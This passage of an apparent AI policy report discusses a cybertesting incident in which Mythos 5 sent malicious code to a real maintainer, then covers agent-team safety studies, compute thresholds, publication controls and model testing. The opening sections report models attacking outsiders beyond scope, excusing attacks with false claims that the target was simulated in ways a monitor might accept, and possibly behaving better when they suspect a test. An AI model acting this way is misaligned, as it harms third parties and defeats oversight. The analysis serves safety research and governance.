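Rates of unsanctioned actions differed widely between models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts such actions in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5. AISI's figures imply 1 run in 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol and none in 44 for the other five models together. All seven models had internet access and no classifiers, so access alone can't explain which of them attacked. However, the nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. One run may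 therefore have led to some of the others.

### Separating the set-up from the model

AISI (2026) announced the results of a longer investigation on October 23, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the details. The researchers replayed the incident with a program that made up the result of every tool call, so the models seemed to be online but couldn't reach anybody.

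In one experiment, researchers added statements to the summary of past work that Mythos 5 relied on just before it submitted the malicious code. The statements said that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it still attacked in every sample, even with 16 additions.

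When the researchers added a section that said not to attack, the attacks fell to 3 in 25. This plain instruction, which the original test lacked, had far more effect than 16 pieces of evidence. Changing the set-up thus had a large effect even though the model's weights stayed the same. Three attacks in 25 is still far too many to rely on the instruction as the only protection.

A second experiment held the set-up steady and changed the model. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

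| Developer | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8: 8%; Mythos 5: 60% | Opus 5: 1%; Mythos 5.1: 0.3%; Opus 5.5: 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5: 0%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 7% | GPT-6 Astra: 32% |

Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 attacked much less, while each newer OpenAI model attacked more. Both trends are hard to interpret. The newer Anthropic models were much more likely to suspect a test of their alignment (whether they act as their developers intend) than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. They may have better tendencies, or they may behave better when they suspect a test. GPT-6 Astra described its tool results as fake in 89% of its runs, and it might attack less if it treated the targets as real.

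The zero for GPT-5.5 isn't very reassuring either. When GPT-5.5, Mythos 5 or Opus 4.8 didn't complete an attack, the main reason it gave was a practical obstacle, such as failing to open an account. The other models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. A model that stops because it can't open an account could become more dangerous if its user gives it one.

The internet connection had a different effect from the instruction or the choice of model. In the simulations, Mythos 5 attacked in most runs but harmed nobody. Removing the live connection didn't improve the model's behavior, but it kept its messages from reaching real people. A test that is meant to be offline can also have a live connection by accident. Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude was told during an outside partner's tests that it was in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration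 error had connected it to the real internet.

All the replays ran with the cyber classifiers off, as in the original test, so they can't show how many attacks those safeguards would have blocked. Monitoring may also be less reliable than it sounds. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks with bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for Claude, though plenty of human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that a monitor reading this reasoning could accept the excuse. They add that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged similar behavior in an earlier incident.

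Since the incident, AISI has stopped treating internet access as the default. It is also building finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a run. These changes would help with any model, including one whose good behavior in tests turns out to be misleading.

### Why a team can act less safely than one agent

Limiting access is harder when a job involves several agents. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that dividing the work can itself make the result less safe, so a developer may not reduce risk by giving each agent only a small part.

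They asked agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and missing a case is fatal. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient. The test set had 100 patients, of whom 28 had sepsis, so the safety goal required treating at least 27:

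average cost = (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

A program could treat only 14 patients within the budget, so it could catch at most half the cases. The agents had to choose between the goals.

The experiment compared one agent with a team of nine running on the same model. In the team, a project manager divided the program into eight parts and gave each to a coder. The coders couldn't message one another, but they could edit files in a shared workspace. Each combination of model and arrangement had about 30 runs.

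With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The models ranked differently on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, so the sepsis results don't show that stronger models make worse teams in general. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17.

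Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams tested the finished program on real data less often, so they discovered less often that it was missing patients. When they did, they were less likely to try to fix the problem, and could regard it as outside their part of the job.

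To check this explanation, the researchers compared the gains from several arrangements before and after accounting for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and attempted a fix. These are averages over the five models:

| Change to the basic team | Rise in share of cases caught | Part of the rise explained by testing, finding and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the team with one agent | 24 points | 84% |
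| Add a group chat | 13 points | 74% |
| Name one coder as safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Have the manager write a safety document | 15 points | 6% |
| Safety lead and document together | 32 points | 62% |

The group chat's gain was not statistically significant, and having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. Combining a safety lead with a document worked best. The document hardly changed how often agents tested the program, and seems to have worked by making them more cautious in their own parts.

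The 84% is a rough figure. Another Claude model judged the agents' behavior from transcripts, knowing how each run had turned out. It had to support its judgments with quotations, but knowing that a program had missed many patients could still have made it more likely to see negligence. The explanation was also weaker on the news task, where these behaviors consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7, and all five models studied were Anthropic's.

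A higher safety score isn't always better, since a program that treats everybody catches every case but costs $4,000 a patient. Srinivasan and colleagues used the single agent's choice as their standard because it reflects how the model weighs the two goals when it is responsible for the whole job. By that standard, the agent team's programs were less safe, even though nobody had changed the model's weights or given the agents dangerous access.

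This complicates the access claim. The safety lead needed no new technical permission, since the coders in the basic team could already edit one another's files. It received an instruction to take responsibility for the whole program and the authority to change any part of it. Strict limits on each agent might have made things worse by preventing the lead from repairing the other agents' work. Narrow jobs also helped the 2025 espionage group, whose harness gave Claude pieces of an attack that each looked harmless on its own. A developer who restricts most of a team's agents therefore still needs one that can see the whole task and change the result. That agent needs the closest supervision because its access is broader.

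## Rules that attach to training runs and to published research

Most laws on advanced AI decide which models they cover by the number of operations used in training. No one could have predicted from that count the update that made GPT-4o flatter users, or the break-in at the Medicare portal.

### Where the legal lines are

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities" and poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of harm on a large scale. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, though it may argue that its model is an exception. It must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, guard against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can put a model below this threshold in the same class because of its test results or its number of business users.

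American states use a threshold ten times higher. California's governor signed the first state frontier law, SB 53, in September 2025, and New York and Illinois followed. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, reports that recent state laws define a frontier model as a foundation model (one that can serve many purposes) trained with more than 10^26 operations. In California and New York, the heaviest duties fall on companies that also have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's duties start in January 2027. They include strict protocols to stop users from creating bioweapons or autonomous hacking tools, annual audits and prompt incident reports, according to *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump's Opposition to State-Level Laws*.

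These laws count post-training toward a model's total training compute. The European total includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. California's includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes. But many useful changes add almost nothing to the total.

### The one-third rule

When a developer improves its own model, the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat the result as the same model, so the developer's duties continue. A different company that modifies the model may have no such duties, but it becomes a provider itself if its modification uses more than one-third of the compute used to train the original. The Commission calls this criterion indicative, which leaves some room for judgment. If the company cannot find out how much compute was used to train the original, it uses one-third of the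 relevant legal threshold instead.

For an original model trained with 10^25 operations, the line is:

10^25 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

| Work by a second company | Operations that count | Does it become a provider? |
|---|---|---|
| One enhancement costing 1% of the original training | 10^23 | No |
| Thirty such enhancements | 3 × 10^24 | No |
| Further training at half the original scale | 5 × 10^24 | Yes |
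| A new harness, new tools or wider permissions | 0 | No |

Many of the techniques in Epoch AI's 2023 survey used less than 1% as much compute as pre-training and improved performance as much as increasing training compute at least fivefold. If one of them worked equally well on a model trained with 10^25 operations, the model would perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25, but its official total would rise only to 1.01 × 10^25.

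The rule does catch very large modifications. By the rough estimate given earlier, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.9 × 10^24 operations, which is below the European systemic-risk line. Cursor says it contributed 85% of the compute in Composer 2.5:

total = 5.9 × 10^24 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 3.9 × 10^25

Cursor's share of the training compute for Composer 2.5 is about 17 times the amount that makes a modifier a provider. The total is well past 10^25 but less than half of 10^26, so California's law would not class Composer 2.5 as a frontier model. The model that Cursor is training from scratch would also pass California's 10^26 threshold, at about 4 × 10^26, if "ten times the total compute" means ten times that of Composer 2.5.

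The one-third rule covers a company like Cursor, which spends tens of millions of dollars on training, but not a small team that fine-tunes a model for a few thousand dollars and puts it in a good harness. Lowering the fraction would cover more fine-tuners, but any fraction above zero would still miss the harness, which involves no training. A much lower fraction would also burden many harmless projects, such as a hospital tuning a model on its own documents.

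### What the American proposals attach to

Congress has not yet passed a frontier AI law. A June 2026 discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, adopted the states' 10^26-operation definition of a frontier model and added a revenue threshold for frontier developers. As worded, it could also have overridden several state laws, including three that apply to frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). On July 23, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the draft's core provisions as the FRONTIER Act, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*.

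The Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, "counting the original training run and any subsequent substantial modification". A company would have become a frontier developer as soon as it started training such a model. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best* notes that the bill would have let the government suspend a model's development as well as its deployment. The bill would also have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models.

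Trahan has since revised the bill, and two others appeared in the first days of December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The table also includes the proposals that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published on November 30.

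| Proposal | Who tests the models | What the government could stop or limit |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organizations | Dangerous models, though the bill sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Any release of an advanced model without prior approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Dangerous releases, and growth in capabilities or in development inputs beyond set bounds |
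| Amodei's principles | Government agencies or third parties that they license | Releases, internal use and training runs that pose an unacceptable risk |

MONITOR's license applies to public releases, so it would not have covered the agent that broke into the Medicare portal, which OpenAI was running internally. SAFE AI comes closer to covering that case because it would have evaluators test a model before the company uses it, even internally. It also has the broadest reach, since a limit on "inputs to the development of frontier models" could apply to a company's computing, its research or both. Hashim considers it the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

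Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes requiring companies to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, points out that government testing combined with the power to block training would be close to a license to train. Amodei also says that states should remain free to pass stronger laws in most areas, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes that passage with approval.

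His most unusual proposal is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. This is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps to build the next. The rule would restrict one use of the finished model without changing its weights or how the company trained it.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It has also put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated what such delays would achieve, using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a group that favors a much longer slowdown:

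| Measure | Median delay in the forecast |
|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027 | About 2 months before AI fully automates AI research |
| 14-day wait, applied throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks before the same point |
| One six-week delay to pre-training, while other research continues | 2–3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |

The comparison favors the waiting periods because they repeat with each new model, while the pre-training delay happens once. Lifland also thinks the forecast slightly understates that delay's effect, and all these medians come from wide distributions. Still, the last row makes sense, because the company loses much less than six weeks of progress if researchers keep improving their methods and training existing models while the big run is delayed.

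### The case against compute thresholds, and for them

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing, so a fixed threshold will probably miss risky models. Better data, fine-tuning, tools and longer reasoning can all improve a model with little extra training compute. She also gives examples of small new models that beat much larger old ones, such as Meta's Llama 3 8B, which outperformed Falcon 180B, a model released the year before with more than 20 times as many parameters.

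That example is less dramatic when measured in operations. Meta trained the small model on about 15 trillion tokens, and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion:

Llama 3 8B: 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 7.2 × 10^23

Falcon 180B: 6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^24

The newer model used about a fifth of the compute, not a twentieth. Even a fivefold reduction in under a year would quickly make a fixed legal compute threshold outdated.

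Ho and colleagues' estimate of progress in pre-training gives a rough idea of how quickly. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every 8.4 months, then:

compute needed after t months = original compute × 2^(−t ÷ 8.4)

An ability that first took 10^26 operations, the American threshold, would take only 10^25 after about 28 months. The ends of Ho's confidence interval give 15 and 48 months. A company with modest revenue might then reproduce the ability with no special duties. Abilities such as hacking could follow a different schedule.

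Meanwhile, the same threshold covers more and more ordinary models because training compute keeps growing. At the 4.1-fold annual growth cited earlier for notable models, a developer that trains at a tenth of the threshold would cross it in about 20 months.

Hooker suggests a compute threshold that moves with the field, for example by covering a top percentage of recent models, combined with other measures of risk. This would solve the problem of catching too many models. But the threshold would rise as budgets grew, while the compute needed for a given dangerous ability fell. As the gap widened, a regulator would have to be confident that society had adapted to older frontier abilities before it stopped checking for them.

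In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accept many of these limits and defend thresholds only as a first filter for picking out models to examine more closely. They argue that tests of the model, not the amount of compute used to train it, should then determine what precautions it needs.

Compute has practical advantages as a filter. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. Outsiders can check the estimate against records of chips and electricity. Large amounts of compute are expensive, so the filter mostly spares universities and small companies. Compute also tracks ability, at least among the largest models, where Mertens and colleagues found that it explained most of the improvement.

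A rule based directly on capability is harder to start applying, though it sounds better. Anthropic (2026), in a policy framework published in June, proposes covering models with "strong enough capabilities to pose catastrophic risks", along with revenue and spending thresholds to capture very large developers. Someone has to test a model properly to find out whether it is capable enough, and lawmakers have to specify which developers must run the test. They can do that easily with thresholds based on money or compute.

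Hooker is therefore mostly arguing about a different use of the threshold than Heim and Koessler are. Hooker is right that a model below the threshold may be dangerous, and the attacks with cheap open models support her point. Heim and Koessler are right that regulators need some way to choose which models to examine first. The disagreement becomes real when a law uses the threshold as its only test and treats every model below it as safe. The European Commission can partly address this problem through its power to designate smaller models, but it would first have to notice that such a model was dangerous.

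### A limit on loss instead of compute

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measurement: how well a model predicts text after pre-training. Developers would agree on common limits based on this and other measurements, and would not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the proposal and reactions to it.

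The measurement is usually stated as loss or as perplexity, which is easier to picture:

loss = average of −ln(probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next)

perplexity = e^loss

Perplexity measures a model's average uncertainty about the next token, so lower is better. A model with a loss of 2 has a perplexity of about 7.4, which is equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely tokens.

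Measuring loss addresses Hooker's complaint about efficiency, because two developers that reach the same loss get the same reading even if one used a tenth as much compute as the other. A METR staff member, writing under the name Tenobrus, calls perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" because so much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

But a limit on loss handles post-training much worse than the existing laws do, because developers measure loss before reinforcement learning begins. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the clearest example in OpenAI's data. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, which fits SemiAnalysis's claim that OpenAI built o3 on GPT-4o. A limit on loss would have treated the two models as equal, while total compute would have risen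 at least a little.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied by publishing the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but says it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that a limit on pre-training would give companies more reason to push reinforcement learning, which is harder to keep aligned, or to look for better training methods while they waited.

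A company could also cheat by making a capable model score badly on the perplexity test. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a highly capable model that never writes the letter Z. A single Z in the test text would make the model's perplexity infinite, because the model gives that letter a probability of zero and −ln(0) is infinite. The model would therefore appear very weak. Auditors would spot that trick at once, but subtler ones might look like ordinary choices about training data or how to split text into tokens.

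Larsen and colleagues support the proposal anyway, as one part of a larger system. They worry more that researchers will keep finding better methods while a limit stops them from training better models. Those unused methods can leak or be stolen, and a company that later broke the limit could use them to catch up very quickly. They would therefore restrict progress in pre-training methods as well as training runs.

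### The last stage with few companies

Another argument for rules on training runs is that only a few organizations can attempt a frontier pre-training run, which needs many chips, a lot of power and specialized staff. Each later stage is open to more people. This argument holds even if most dangerous ability emerges after pre-training.

| Stage | An example from earlier in this account | Approximate cost |
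|---|---|---|
| Pre-training a large model | Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 | $7 million to $33 million |
| Teaching an existing model to reason | DeepSeek's R1 | $294,000 |
| Removing most of a model's refusals | Lermen and colleagues, with Llama 2-Chat | Under $200 |
| Putting a model in an attack harness | The French-speaking activist | The harness was free |

A government can inspect the companies in the first row, but it could never find everyone in the last row. On this view, a rule on training runs only has to ensure that developers consider what thousands of other people might later do with a very capable base model before they release it. The rule doesn't have to measure all the danger in a finished product. The argument is strongest when the developer plans to publish the weights, because it can't take them back.

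How well a rule on training runs works depends on whether later gains need a new base model. The evidence on exploitation suggests that they often do. The jump in exploitation ability from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was far larger than any achieved by changing a harness, and attackers could not build that ability from older models with public tools.

Larsen and colleagues are less sure, because they find it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human. If so, the stage with few actors is already partly over, at least for developers who hold those models. The weights of some strong models, such as Kimi K2.5, are also already public.

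Timing is also a practical weakness, because a regulator has only forecasts at the start of a run. Kaplan's loss curve can help predict the base model, but not what reinforcement learning will add a year later or what a user will connect to the result. A regulator that blocks runs on such limited evidence will stop some harmless ones, and one that allows them needs a way to reassess them later. Amodei's version at least adds another assessment when the company first uses the model internally, while that company alone still holds the weights.

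### What GPT-2's staged release achieved

Controls on publication are meant to slow the spread of knowledge, much as rules on training runs are meant to slow the spread of models. The first well-known experiment with publication controls in language modeling involved both knowledge and models.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that wrote unusually fluent text. It published a paper describing the model, but withheld the full weights, the training data and the training code, because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It then released larger and larger versions over nine months:

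| Month in 2019 | Size of the released model |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

Before then, in August, two graduate students from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter version, which had taken roughly $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Six months earlier, OpenAI had withheld the full model but published a paper explaining the approach. GPT-2 was largely a bigger version of OpenAI's previous model, trained on more text, so reproducing it took engineering and money rather than a new discovery.

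OpenAI used the time to study the risks with outside partners. One group asked people to rate the credibility of the generated text out of 10. The largest model scored 6.91, the next 6.72 and the 355-million-parameter version 6.07, so the last step in the release added little to the danger created by the earlier steps. OpenAI also built a detector that recognized the full model's output about 95% of the time. When it released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

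That record could mean that staged release gave people time to prepare, or that GPT-2 was never dangerous enough to need it. The case can't settle which, because we can't observe what would have happened if OpenAI had released the full model at once. It does provide a decent estimate of how long withholding a model stays effective when the method is known and the cost is moderate.

Anthropic staged access to Mythos Preview more purposefully in 2026. It gave selected organizations access first so that they could repair their software before others had a similar tool. Reproducing the ability also cost far more than $50,000. Staging is more useful when defenders have specific work to do in the extra months.

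### Does publishing help attackers or defenders?

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe generalized this idea in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). People in AI often borrowed their view of publication from computer security, where researchers generally believe that disclosing a flaw helps defenders more than attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers can't assume the same about their own field.

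They compare how much a publication increases attackers' ability to do harm with how much it increases everyone else's ability to prevent it. The effect on attackers depends on whether they already had the knowledge or would soon have found it themselves, and whether they have the skill and money to use it. The effect on defenders depends on the same factors, and also on whether a solution exists, whether someone has the resources to find it, and whether there is a practical way to spread it.

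A company can usually fix a software flaw and send the repair to every customer within days. Many harms from AI can't be fixed this way. If a paper makes it easier to imitate a person's voice, for example, the weakness is people's habit of trusting familiar voices, which a software update can't change.

Their questions give different answers for different things that an AI developer might publish:

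| What someone publishes | Who can use it to attack | What defenders get |
|---|---|---|
| A software flaw, once a repair exists | Anyone, against systems without the repair | A specific fix |
| A working attack harness | Anyone with a suitable model | A way to test their own networks and learn the tool's habits |
| A new way to train large models | Those who can pay for a large run | Little directly, apart from better defensive models later |
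| The weights of a capable model | Anyone with the hardware, after removing its refusals | A model to study and to run privately |

No single policy fits all the rows. Few dangerous people can afford to use a new training method at first, but those few include rival companies and governments. A harness gives attackers less new ability than a better model would, but almost everyone can use it on the day it appears. Public harnesses contributed to the rise in attacks that the National Cyber Security Centre reported. Standard security practices would have stopped nearly all of those attacks, so defenders mostly faced the last problem Shevlane and Dafoe describe, getting known solutions to everyone who needs them.

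### What secrecy can still achieve

If the novelty claim is right, a ban on new papers would do little to limit risky AI capability. It would have the least effect on harnesses, since anyone can already download the code for OpenClaw and PentAGI.

Commercial secrecy gives some idea of how long a hidden method stays an advantage. In the case of o1, DeepSeek had a similar model after about four months. Secrecy still had some use, since that is longer than either of the waiting periods in Amodei's essay. But hiding a method works only for a limited time when the product that depends on it is on sale.

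A method is likely to stay secret longer if the product reveals little about it and testing it takes a huge training run. Anthropic's undisclosed advance behind Mythos Preview may be such a case. If a law restricted research publication at all, such methods would be the most sensible target, but they are also the ones companies least want to publish. A ban would therefore add little, except perhaps to stop employees from taking the method to a new job. Protecting the files from theft might achieve more.

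Secrecy also makes oversight harder. Without published work, outsiders couldn't have calculated what fine-tuning costs or known that training on human approval can produce flattery. Pachocki said that publishing OpenAI's loss figures gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but decided that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Those figures describe how good the models are without explaining how to make them. A sensible control would encourage companies to publish measurements while leaving them free to keep recipes private.

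Some researchers would limit the research itself, whether or not anyone publishes it. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) want companies to log how they use their chips and then move compute away from research that makes AI more capable. In their illustration, this research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, while 51% goes to serving customers. Unlike a publication ban, such a limit would slow the discovery of methods that a company never meant to share. Amodei suggested a similar limit in September, but according to Parekh he now prefers thresholds based on capability, because they reward companies for making models safer.

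The plan depends on deciding which work counts as capabilities activities. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a definition that excludes narrow product development and treats work that needs little computing as negligible. This definition is reasonable if the goal is to slow general progress, since large experiments and training runs use most of the computing. But a team fitting a strong model to a new harness could continue as before, because its work would hardly appear in the log.

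## Rules that attach to deployed systems and to companies

A team that builds harnesses may escape rules based on computing, but it still makes a product and usually belongs to a company. It may also rent its model from a provider that can see how people use it. Governments could therefore attach rules to other things than training runs:

| Rule | What triggers it | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a strong harness and a safety margin | A new model, or a large change to an old one | The model's developer |
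| Duties on downstream developers | Modifying a model or building a product on it | The company that makes the change |
| Duties on the company as a whole | The company's size or spending | A few large developers |
| Monitoring and incident reporting | Use of the model, or something going wrong | Whoever runs the model |

### Is safety a property of a model?

The best-known argument for looking beyond the model is *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that whether an output does harm usually depends on facts the model doesn't have. A phishing email can have the same wording as an honest marketing email, so a model that refused to write anything a fraudster could use would have to refuse a lot of ordinary office work. They would put most defenses outside the model, such as in filters that check the links in emails.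 They still think testing models is useful, mainly as early warning of what attackers may soon be able to do.

The 2025 espionage campaign fits their argument well, because Claude could not reliably identify the campaign from any one of the small tasks it was given.

One reply is that some abilities are dangerous in almost any deployment. In September 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest cyber risk rating, Critical. It concluded that, "with the right tools and access", the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The rating depends on tools, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines part of the Critical level in terms of a "tool-augmented model". But hacking tools are far easier to get than models like Astra, so it makes sense to attach special precautions to the model.

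Another reply is that companies use models before they release them. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal had no customers, so a rule that applied only from release would have come too late. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it.

These replies limit Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion but don't refute it. Testing a model can show that almost any product built on it will need strong protection, even though it can't show that every such product will be safe.

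### Testing with a strong harness

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test, through better prompts, tools and harnesses, and sometimes extra training. Poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, cites a study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 33% of a set of software bugs with light elicitation and 62.2% with more effort. In Starace's own experiment, on general assistant tasks, the choice of harness changed one model's score by as much as 28 percentage points. Including runs that a software fault may have spoiled reduces that maximum to 14 points. The results did not support Starace's prediction that more capable models would be less sensitive to the harness.

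Even good elicitation only covers the methods that exist on the day of the test, so a careful tester also leaves a margin for later improvements. METR did both when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from late 2025:

1. It measured the model's time horizon, at a 50% success rate, as 2 hours 42 minutes.
2. It looked for reasons why this might be too low. Two other harnesses seemed to do worse than its own. Removing seven faulty tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes.
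3. It projected past growth six months ahead and took the high end of the range, 13 hours 25 minutes. The projection allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had been using a similarly capable model internally before the release.
4. It compared the result with the level it considered dangerous. METR judged that even a 20-hour horizon would fall short of what an AI would need to speed up AI research tenfold, or to survive and spread without human help.

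The margin between the measurement and the projection was:

13 hours 25 minutes ÷ 2 hours 42 minutes ≈ 5

This fivefold margin assumes that progress follows its earlier trend, and METR warned that an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in compute could break that trend. METR also relied on OpenAI's assurance that the company had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify this, and an outside tester can't easily account for a harness that the developer has not shared.

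Developers also set margins in their own safety policies. The policies began as voluntary, but according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, they served as a foundation for the frontier laws in California, New York and the European Union. Current versions include Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to comply with the California and EU rules.

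| Developer | Margin for later improvement | What prompts a new assessment or report |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No fixed number | Three to six months passing, the release of a significantly more capable model, or an internal model with significantly greater risks |
| Google | Alert thresholds that should give warning before a model reaches a dangerous level | A new version with materially better performance, if the improvement could undermine the case for accepting the risk |
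| OpenAI | Test results count as a lower bound, and OpenAI has treated a model as over the line when it could not rule that out | A six-monthly check, further post-training, riskier use or integration in OpenAI's systems, or a serious incident |

Anthropic's earlier testing method was more specific, and included using 1% of compute for elicitation and leaving a sixfold buffer below the dangerous level. Anthropic dropped both numbers in October 2024, explaining that specific methods can become outdated and that the science of testing could not yet support a precise buffer. Later events support this explanation, since Epoch AI's central estimate for the gain from reasoning training was tenfold, and that change alone could have used up the whole buffer.

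The October 2024 update also relaxed the schedule for full assessments. It called for one after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements, up from three months. Anthropic said the shorter limit had led teams to test often at the expense of thoroughness. The longer limit also lets more improvements accumulate between tests. Anthropic's current policy still has a regular schedule, but gives the company more discretion in judging whether a model is significantly more capable.

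All three policies could miss a harness somebody else builds. Google looks for changes in ability after its own post-training runs, and OpenAI's mention of integrations concerns its own systems. Google acknowledges that others may put much more effort into eliciting dangerous abilities than it puts into assessing them. It tries to allow for this by testing with harnesses and computing budgets like those others will probably use. That approach works best for improvements people can already foresee.

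### Disclosing the harness

A test result is hard to interpret if nobody knows which harness produced it. Zhang and colleagues propose that every published score for an agent come with a "Harness Card" covering seven subjects:

- where the agent runs and how many steps it may take
- its tools
- what enters its context and how the harness compresses it
- when it retries or stops
- what the harness records
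- how it checks its work
- what it may do without human approval

They also want model comparisons to hold the harness constant or vary it systematically. The smallest test that varies the harness runs two models in each of two harnesses, which gives four scores. If one model leads in the first harness and trails in the second, neither harness alone gives a reliable ranking.

A safety inspector wants to know the most a model can do, so it makes more sense to try several harnesses and report the highest score than to use one standard harness for every model. Zhang and colleagues accept a standard harness as one valid way to compare models, which is the purpose of a ranking, but point out that any standard harness suits some models better than others.

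Disclosure can't force a developer to choose a strong harness. Companies look for a good one when they want a high score on a public leaderboard, but they have a reason to make less effort in a test of hacking ability, where a high score can bring extra duties and delay a release. A Harness Card would at least let outsiders notice a weak harness. For dangerous abilities, the full harness code should probably go only to inspectors, because publishing it would give attackers a working tool.

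### Duties on those who build on a model

The developer of a model can't test every product that others will build on it. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), by Sophie Williams, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, considers who should be responsible. It uses "downstream developers" for people who fine-tune or otherwise modify somebody else's model. Such developers can add dangerous abilities or remove safeguards, which could defeat the purpose of rules on the original developer.

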